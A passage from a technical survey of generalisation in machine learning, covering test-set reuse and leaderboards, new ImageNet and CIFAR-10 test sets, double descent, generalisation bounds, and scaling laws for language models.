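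With a step of 1 point, a published error can improve at most about 100 times, however many models a team submits. This limits the number of paths the team's work can take, and a union bound over those paths gives a guarantee. For 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, the guarantee is loose, about 16 points at the best step size. But a million submissions widen it only to 19 points, whereas a million random guesses on an ordinary leaderboard would reveal practically every label.

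Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no step size. It publishes a new error only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on predicting photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed because there had been little overfitting.

The Ladder has weaknesses that matter in real contests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting on small test sets, which are common in biomedical contests.

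### 120 Kaggle competitions

These results show only what could happen. Records from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, help to show what usually does. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners. Contestants can adapt their models to the public part but get no feedback from the private one. If the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a difference in scores beyond chance is a sign of adaptive overfitting.

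In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions that measured accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points and about as likely to favour the private part as the public one. The top tenth of submissions are the most likely to have overfitted. In one insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, this group did better on the public part, but only by about 1 point.

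Five competitions had larger differences. Four had small test sets or data from very few people (one used brain recordings from seven people), and in the fifth the organisers had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. With a stricter statistical test, they found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, so they do not rule out mild overfitting. Kaggle also hides its test labels, whereas anyone could download the labels for the image benchmarks that researchers had used for years.

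### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of those benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same source collection, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them, as the makers of ImageNet had done.

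Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the models' ranking by accuracy barely changed.

Let $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ be a model's error on the two test sets, and $P$ and $Q$ the distributions that the sets came from. Then

$$E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{old}}=\big[R_P-E_{\text{old}}\big]+\big[R_Q-R_P\big]+\big[E_{\text{new}}-R_Q\big]$$

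**rise in error = adaptive overfitting + shift gap + chance in the new sample**

With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about 1 point at most, with 95% confidence. The first bracket also contains some chance error from the old test set. Nobody can separate the other two terms for a single model, but comparing many models helps. The newest models lost the least accuracy. If reuse were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning on the old test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

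A slightly harder test set would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model in which a classifier of skill $s$ is right about an image of difficulty $t$ with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

Raising the average difficulty without changing the variance lowers the number in brackets by the same amount for every classifier. For CIFAR-10, subtracting 0.45 from that number reproduces the new accuracies to within half a percentage point.

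| CIFAR-10 model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old accuracy after subtracting 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The best classifier loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy because it has few images near the limit of its ability, although its error rate still nearly triples, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Recht and colleagues offer their theoretical model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. They also acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. The Kaggle results make that less likely, since competitions with a random split showed no such loss.

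### How the new images were selected

The Mechanical Turk workers each saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set based on how many workers selected each picture, and checked the labels in all three by hand.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
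|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any image selected by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread in accuracy among nearly all the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The reported drop of 11 to 14 points comes from the first rule, which they preferred because the original images had an average share of 71%.

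In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued that this matching was itself biased, because each share was estimated from only about ten workers. Suppose 90% of workers would select an easy image and 60% would select a hard one. Suppose also that a quarter of the original test images are hard, and three quarters of the new candidates are. Among images that eight out of ten workers selected, 17% of the originals and 65% of the candidates would be hard. Matching the observed shares therefore produces a harder test set. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

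They attribute most of the drop to harder images, which strengthens the case that reusing the test set was not the main cause. But this also means the new test was a less faithful copy of the old one than it seemed, so the drop is weaker evidence that the models fail on a faithful copy.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt had suggested one explanation in 2015. If researchers build on a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best, they behave much like the Ladder without intending to.

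*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, which is that models tend to make similar mistakes. If two models were each 80% accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 32% of cases, and the difference between their scores on 10,000 cases would have a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. If they differed on only 5% of cases, the standard error would be 0.22 points. Similar models are therefore less likely to overtake one another by luck.

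Having many classes may also make a test set harder to overfit. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work that supports this. It also examined automatic searches over the settings of learning programs, and found no overfitting of the choice of settings in about 60% of them and some in the rest.

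### When accuracies move together

The regular pattern in the new test sets suggested that accuracy on familiar data might predict accuracy under other shifts too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and an artificial task of judging an object's pose. The relationship held across different network designs, settings, amounts of training data and training times. Models still lost accuracy under the shifts, but by a predictable amount.

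*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a related pattern to estimate accuracy without new labels. Where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to lie on nearly the same line. An analyst can therefore find the line by measuring agreement on unlabelled inputs, then use it to estimate accuracy. This assumes that the labels keep their meaning. At the hospital that codes disease as 0 and health as 1, the networks would agree as often as before, but almost all their predictions would be wrong.

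Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue images in WILDS. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can become negative when training labels contain errors and the inputs have many irrelevant features. A model can use these features to fit the wrong labels, which may do little harm until a shift changes the features. Shortcuts can also reverse the ranking of models. In the chest X-ray experiment, the network with the lowest held-out score did best in Indiana. A single scale of difficulty cannot describe that result, because the Indiana X-rays were hard only for networks that relied on recognising the hospital.

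### Rankings and scores

Hardt, who had worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, concludes in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another, but their scores do not. He summarises this conclusion in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era networks on ImageNot from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

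This holds best for models whose scores are far apart. On the new ImageNet test set, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but the two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old one.

Hardt does not extend the conclusion to language models, which may have been trained on very different amounts of material like the test. He proposes training each model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, giving A an average rank of 1.33 and B 1.67. Now add two weak models that do worse than both on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

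Some critics accept the result about rankings but caution against inferring too much from it. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes testing AI systems with exams designed for people, agrees that benchmarks can reliably rank models trained on the same data. It objects to comparisons between models and humans, because a model that beats people on one task may not beat them on another. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate* (2026), calls the work of Recht and colleagues "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The order of the models held on a new, harder sample of the same task, but it can still change if some developers train for the test more than others, or if all the best models score near the maximum. Koyejo adds that a ranking is enough for a researcher who wants to know which model is better, but a regulator who must decide whether a system is safe to release needs to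 know how often it fails.

The blog post *train test split* (2025) argues that it goes too far to say benchmarks can't predict performance on new data. Its author has seen many cases where a test set that closely matches the data a model will meet in use predicts its performance there very well. Companies often keep such a test set current by adding recent cases and moving old ones into the training data. This works when the distribution changes slowly, and it also limits how long anyone can tune a model to the same test cases.

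## 2017 to 2026: networks that fit noise and still generalise

Vapnik and Chervonenkis could guarantee a small generalisation gap only for model classes that cannot fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016; conference version 2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether successful image networks meet that condition. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes, then trained standard networks without changing their size, the optimiser or any other setting. The networks fit the random labels, and researchers still disagree about how to explain the paper's results.

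| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

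Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though the labels had no relation to the images. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network correctly predicted 95.2% of more than a million random training labels.

The Inception network therefore had a generalisation gap of about 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones. The model class and the optimiser were the same in both cases, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference. Training cannot be confined to a small, simple part of the class either, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, that would have stopped the networks from fitting random labels.

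Regularisation does not explain the difference either, because Inception reached 85.8% test accuracy without random cropping or a penalty on large weights, compared with 89.1% with both.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ different inputs with $d$ numbers each. The network projects every input onto a line and places one threshold just below each projected point. Setting the threshold weights in order from left to right gives each point its label without changing the outputs for earlier points. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had.

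When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, but fitting the noise did not destroy what the networks had learned from the correct labels.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues measured the test error of neural networks, decision trees and averages of many trees on both sides of the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Below the threshold, test error fell and then rose as models grew, matching the U-shaped curve in textbooks. Above it, test error fell again, in some cases to below the lowest point of the U, although the textbook curve suggests that a model able to fit noise exactly should predict badly.

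In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found this double descent in large modern networks, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. It also appeared when they trained a single network for longer. Near the threshold, more training data could increase the error. Wilson points out that Manfred Opper and colleagues had described double descent in 1989.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the only training example has a single feature, $x=0.1$, and its label contains noise of 1. To fit the label exactly, the coefficient has to be wrong by $1/0.1=10$, which ruins predictions on other inputs. With 100 features of typical size 1, many sets of coefficients fit the label. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares, in which the noise changes each coefficient by only about 0.01. On a new input these changes mostly cancel,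 and the prediction moves by about 0.1.

The same happens with more examples. Suppose there are $n=50$ examples, independent normal features with variance 1, and noise with variance 1. The label depends on ten features whose squared coefficients add up to 2, and an analyst adds irrelevant features until there are $d$ in total. With up to 48 features, the average risk is $1+d/(n-d-1)$. From 52 upwards it is

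$$1+\frac{n}{d-n-1}+2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)$$

where the middle term is the effect of the fitted noise and the last is the part of the true relation that the model misses.

| Features | Average training error | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 49 |
| 49 to 51 | 0.02 or 0 | infinite |
| 52 | 0 | 51 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.95 |

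At the threshold, exactly one set of coefficients fits the data, and those coefficients are often very large. With more features, the model can fit the noise using smaller coefficients. The table also shows that adding data can increase the risk. With 52 features, going from 40 examples to 50 raises the risk from 5.1 to 51 because it brings the model closer to the threshold.

In the second descent here, even the best large model barely improves on the risk of 3.0 that always predicting zero would give. Adding equally strong features makes the noise harmless, but it also makes the model recover less of the signal. With 200 features, the smallest coefficients that fit the data recover on average only a quarter of the true relation.

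### When exact fitting does little harm

In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Roughly, the inputs need to vary a lot in a few directions, which carry the signal, and only slightly in very many others, which absorb the noise.

Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their independent directions. Let $k$ be the smallest number of directions one can set aside so that the variances of the rest add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. For the solution with the smallest coefficients, the noise then adds at most a constant times

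$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\Big),\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

to the risk. If the weak directions all have the same variance, $R_k$ is simply their number. Exact fitting is harmless when both fractions are close to zero and the total variance of all directions is small compared with $n\lambda_1$, so that the signal survives.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten strong features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001. The label depends only on the strong features, plus noise with variance 1. Then $k/n=0.01$ and $n/R_k=0.01$, and a direct calculation gives a risk of about 1.02 for the model that uses all the features. An ordinary regression on the ten strong features alone would have a risk of 1.01, so the larger model is almost as good even though it fits every noisy label exactly. Its weak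 features produce a narrow spike at each training input and nearly cancel out elsewhere.

The balance is easy to upset. With only 2,000 weak features, the noise would add about 1 to the risk. With 100,000 weak features of variance 0.01, their total variance would be 1,000, and the fitted coefficients of the strong features would be only about half their true size. Real data may not meet the conditions, and a deep network is not a linear regression on fixed features. Experiments with networks usually find that fitting label noise moderately worsens generalisation, as Zhang and colleagues found.

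### Old inputs and new ones

In 2024 Alicia Curth offered a simpler reason why these results surprised statisticians. Many textbook intuitions come from problems with fixed inputs, where the model predicts new labels for the same inputs it was trained on, whereas machine learning tests models on new inputs.

Exact fitting is always harmful when the inputs are fixed. At its training inputs, every model that fits exactly behaves like a lookup table, with an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$. The large regression above has an error of 2.0 at its training inputs and 1.02 at new ones. Making the model larger doesn't change the expected error at the training inputs, so a second descent is also impossible with fixed inputs.

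New inputs can also remove the trade-off between bias and variance. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the training cases were at the whole numbers, $g(x)$ was $x^2/10$, and using one neighbour gave no bias because the test inputs were training inputs. At the new input $x=10.4$, where the true value is 10.82, the average prediction is 10 with one neighbour and 11.05 with two. Going from one neighbour to two reduces the size of the bias from 0.82 to 0.23 and halves the variance.

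Curth's argument explains why statisticians did not expect models to fit their training data exactly and still generalise. It shows that this is possible, but does not predict which models will do it. Curth and colleagues had also argued in 2023 that the double descent curve for linear regression, trees and boosting becomes U-shaped again when one measures model size by the effective number of parameters used on new inputs. They did not cover deep networks.

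### A limit on uniform convergence

After Zhang's experiment, theorists tried to make the older bounds useful again by counting only the models that training produces on realistic data. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that this approach can fail no matter how far theorists narrow the set of models.

Their argument works for a linear classifier. A version with round numbers has 1,000 training examples, each with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Each input $x$ has one signal feature, equal to $0.0224\,y$, and 100,000 random noise features whose squares add up to about 1. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the coefficients to a multiple of the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the examples. The classifier gets a case right if the case's label times its score is positive.

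| Case | Signal part | Noise part | Label times score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case | 0.5 | 0 ± 0.1 | about 0.5, right |
| Training case | 0.5 | 1 ± 0.1 | about 1.5, right |
| Training case with its noise features reversed | 0.5 | −1 ± 0.1 | about −0.5, wrong |

The classifier makes almost no mistakes on new cases, but it gets all 1,000 reversed cases wrong, and the reversed sample was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between a model's error on a sample and its error on the population. The bound has to hold, on nearly every sample, for all the models in the class at once, including the classifier trained on the original sample. That classifier's gap on the reversed sample is nearly 100 percentage points, so the bound cannot be much below 100 points, even though the classifier is nearly perfect on new cases.

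Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a neural network trained to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. A useless uniform bound is therefore not evidence of poor generalisation, although their result does not prove that every network used in practice behaves this way.

When labels are noisy, even the best possible model is wrong on some fraction $q$ of fresh labels, and any model with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least $q$. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that more data cannot bring the gap below $q$, so no theory in which the gap vanishes with more data can apply to models that fit noisy labels exactly.

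### Wilson's case for the old theory

Wilson argues that none of this requires rethinking generalisation. A model needs enough flexibility to fit anything, together with a preference for simple functions among those that fit. The illustration is again a polynomial whose penalty grows with the power of $x$. It minimises

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j\gamma^jw_j^2,\qquad\gamma>1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. With $\gamma=10$, a coefficient on $x^5$ costs 10,000 times as much as an equal one on $x$.

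Suppose a polynomial of degree 15 has to pass through two data points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If every coefficient is penalised equally, the solution with the smallest penalty gives each power from $x$ to $x^{15}$ a coefficient of 1/15 and predicts 0.07 at $x=0.5$. With $\gamma=10$, which penalises higher powers more heavily, the solution is close to $0.9x+0.09x^2+0.009x^3+\dots$ and predicts 0.47. A straight line would predict 0.5. The two polynomials belong to the same class and fit the data equally well, and they differ only because of the penalty. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty describes smooth data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly, much as the image networks did.

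A modified union bound turns this preference into a guarantee. The earlier version divided the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the models. One can instead give each model $f$ its own share $P(f)\,\delta$, as long as one fixes the shares before seeing the data and they add up to no more than $\delta$. Models with larger shares get tighter bounds. If the shares favour models that a computer can store in few bits, then a model whose compressed file takes $C$ bits has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error rate of at most

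$$R_P(f)\le R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1.28 million training images, about the size of ImageNet, and 95% confidence, the penalty depends on the file as follows.

| Compressed size | Bits | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 8,000,000 | 1.47 |
| 50 kilobytes | 400,000 | 0.33 |
| 1.15 kilobytes | 9,200 | 0.05 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound for the one-megabyte file is useless. The bound for 50 kilobytes gives a weak guarantee. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a billion-parameter network would get the same bound if it compressed to the same size.

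PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the 1990s, extend the idea to a random choice among many models. If a set of networks that all do well holds a fraction $p$ of the prior probability, $\ln(1/p)$ replaces the file size. This term is smaller for a network that tolerates small changes to its weights, because the weights don't need to be precise. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to get meaningful bounds for networks with many more parameters than examples. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of parameters into a space of far fewer dimensions, which let them guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with 95% confidence.

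These bounds also differ between true and random labels, because true labels allow much smaller files. A file that reproduces $n$ random labels from ten classes needs at least about $3.3n$ bits, which makes the penalty at least 1.07 for any $n$.

Compression bounds do less well at explaining why fitting noise can be harmless. Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels in a two-class problem at random. A model that fits all of them has to store which ones are flipped, which takes about 0.72 bits per example. The bound's penalty is then at least 0.50, so it guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin, even if the model's error on fresh labels is only slightly above the unavoidable 20%. Wilson's polynomial shows that a preference for simplicity can coexist with exact fitting, but the compression bound cannot confirm good generalisation when there is this much noise.

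Sterkenburg and colleagues make the more basic objection that a compression bound is tight only if models that fit the data happen to compress well under the shares assigned to models in advance. That depends on the problem, whereas capacity bounds limit the gap between training and test error for any data distribution. Which models count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them. Wilson replies that translating between programming languages usually adds only kilobytes. A few kilobytes hardly matter for a 50-kilobyte file, but they do for one of 1.15 kilobytes. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that part of the answer may lie in how people collect and organise data, which could make simple patterns easier to find.

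### A preference built into the architecture

Wilson's bound applies to a model regardless of how it was found, so it does not explain why training finds compressible models. Many researchers attribute this to the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out that in linear regression, gradient descent picks the solution with the smallest coefficients. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin.

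Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed the optimiser altogether. They studied a network drawn uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this procedure on a large network, but any success it has must come from the architecture and the data. They proved that if a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random exact fit of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error of roughly

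$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The reason is that a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. Suppose a small network with ten layers of ten units explains the data, and the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units and about ten million weights. Ten units in each layer can copy the small network while strongly negative biases keep the other 990 switched off. The weights leading out of the switched-off units can then take any value without effect. Only the weights leading out of the copying units matter, about $10\times1{,}000\times10=100{,}000$ of them.

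If each of those must lie within a thousandth of its range, a fraction of about $1000^{-100{,}000}$ of all large networks will work. With enough data, networks that fit by luck are even rarer. A network with error rate $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ training examples right with probability of about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so with ten million examples, the working networks outnumber the lucky ones once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 7%. Treating all ten million weights as constrained would raise this threshold to a useless 690%. The theorem requires more precision than a thousandth because small changes can grow from layer to layer, and this adds the extra factor $d$.

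The error bound still increases with $W$ and $D$, whereas double descent shows that larger networks often do better. The protection against noise is also weak. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training labels is corrupted, the bound on disagreement with the uncorrupted labels is roughly $W\varepsilon$, so at a width of 1,000 it becomes useless when 0.1% of labels are wrong. The theorem also requires that a small network explains the data, which is again an assumption about the problem.

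### Noise that does not reach the test predictions

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, look for the explanation in how training changes a network's predictions. Each update changes the predictions on many training examples at once, and the network can make some patterns of change much faster than others. In the simplest case, where these patterns stay fixed, training removes a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the error along a pattern with speed $\lambda$ by time $t$. At $t=5$, it has removed 99.3% of the error along a pattern with speed 1, but only 0.5% along one with speed 0.001.

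Regularities in the data tend to lie along fast patterns, while random label noise spreads over all patterns. If 100 of 10,000 patterns are fast, only about 1% of the noise lies along them. Litman and Guo call the patterns that training has not moved at all the reservoir, and the rest the signal channel. They prove that error along a reservoir pattern does not affect any test prediction, because the network never changed its weights in response to that error. This holds even if the network's internal features change a lot during training.

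Some noise lies in the signal channel, but Litman and Guo argue that training on small random batches suppresses it. A real regularity pushes the weights the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of random differences between batches grows only with the square root. After 10,000 steps of one unit each, the regularity has moved the weights 10,000 units and the random differences have moved them about 100. However, noisy labels that are reused throughout training also push the weights consistently in one direction. To show that this effect shrinks as the dataset grows, Litman and Guo have to assume that replacing a few examples barely changes the training gradients.

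The account is best suited to networks that do not fit their noise completely. Noise in the reservoir remains as training error, so a network that has fitted every wrong label has no noise left in the reservoir. When the patterns are fixed and the network fits its training data exactly, Litman and Guo's formula requires test predictions to respond only weakly to the slow patterns, which is close to Bartlett's condition on weak directions.

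They also derived a training rule that updates a weight only when the average gradient in a batch is large enough compared with its variation between examples. In a task on division in modular arithmetic, an ordinary optimiser took 29,450 steps to reach 95% accuracy on held-out problems, and their rule took 5,950. When they fine-tuned a small language model on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed, the rule raised final accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results support the idea that ignoring noisy gradients helps, but a different theory could have led to a similar rule.

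### Where experiments separate the accounts

The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about what would happen if one changed the optimiser, the architecture or the labels.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Compressed size | Networks that compress to smaller files have smaller guaranteed gaps, whichever optimiser found them |
| Optimiser | Networks drawn at random from those that fit the data do much worse than trained ones |
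| Architecture | Random networks that fit the data also do well, once there is enough data compared with the smallest network that explains it |
| Course of training | Blocking updates that consist mostly of noise lowers test error |

The clearest test so far compares trained networks with random ones that also fit the data. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that guessing weights until a network fitted the data could give results competitive with ordinary training. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein instead found that guessed networks did worse, but guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. In 2026 Entao Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on larger datasets. In many of their tasks, typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as trained ones.

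Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$, which makes it possible to estimate how many of the roughly $2^{76{,}000}$ settings fit the data and reach each test accuracy. Their algorithm wanders through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time and gradually discourages itself from returning to accuracies it has already visited. The amount of discouragement needed shows how common each accuracy is. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

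| Training examples | Test accuracy of a typical random exact fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The difference was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all six combinations of network and dataset, though in one case it grew between 300 and 600. This partly supports both sides. With little data, good generalisation depends largely on the optimiser, while with more data even a random exact fit learns a lot. But at 600 examples the random network still makes more than twice as many errors as the trained one, and the experiment cannot show whether the difference would disappear with 50,000.

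The effect of network size is less clear. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, doubling the width of the hidden layer slightly improved random networks in five of six comparisons. But Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random exact fits generalise worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a network. It is therefore too strong to claim that architecture alone is generally enough for good generalisation.

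All these explanations of population risk assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Litman and Guo's reservoir result holds for any test set, but it shows only that some errors do not reach the predictions, not that the patterns the network learned will still be valid. A preference for simplicity can even make the effects of a shift worse. In the cow example, checking for grass may well be simpler than recognising an animal's shape, so a learner that favours simple rules would be more likely to rely on grass.

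## 2020 to 2026: language models trained on much of the public web

Zhang and colleagues trained their image networks on the same 50,000 pictures many times, whereas developers of large language models had more web text than they could train on even once. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

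OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text but less than one pass through its much larger web crawl. Although the model had 175 billion parameters, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports only a small gap between its loss on training text and on held-out text. The gap hardly grew with model size or training time, which suggested that the held-out text was slightly harder and that the model had not overfitted much.

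### Why a single pass hardly overfits

The usual loss for a language model is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 13.5% gives a loss of 2 nats, and assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 11 nats.

In single-pass training, the program takes a batch of text that the model has never seen, records the model's loss on it, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and moves on to a new batch. The recorded loss comes from before the adjustment. If the batches are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and $w_t$ stands for the weights when batch $t$ arrives, then

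$$\mathbb E\big[\text{loss on batch } t\mid w_t\big]=R_P(w_t)$$

In single-pass training, each batch works as a held-out set until the model learns from it. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, concludes that such training minimises the population risk directly, whereas training on repeated data minimises a substitute for it.

The recorded loss differs slightly from training error as defined earlier, which is the finished model's loss on all its training text. The finished model may have memorised some of that text, so its loss there may be lower than the recorded loss. Web pages also get copied, so even a single pass through the text can include the same passage more than once unless the developers remove duplicates first.

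Regularisation mostly hinders training when there is little overfitting to prevent. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argued that it only slows down training that lasts for one epoch, or one pass through the data. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions.

### A scaling law with three terms

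Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and used their training losses as unbiased estimates of test loss. For a model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ tokens, they fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is that added by training on too little text.

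Their published constants were slightly wrong, because their fitting program stopped too early and they rounded the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a figure and obtained $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $\alpha=0.348$, $B=2085$ and $\beta=0.366$. The table applies these constants to two DeepMind models trained with similar amounts of computation.

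| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and for a fixed amount of computation, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

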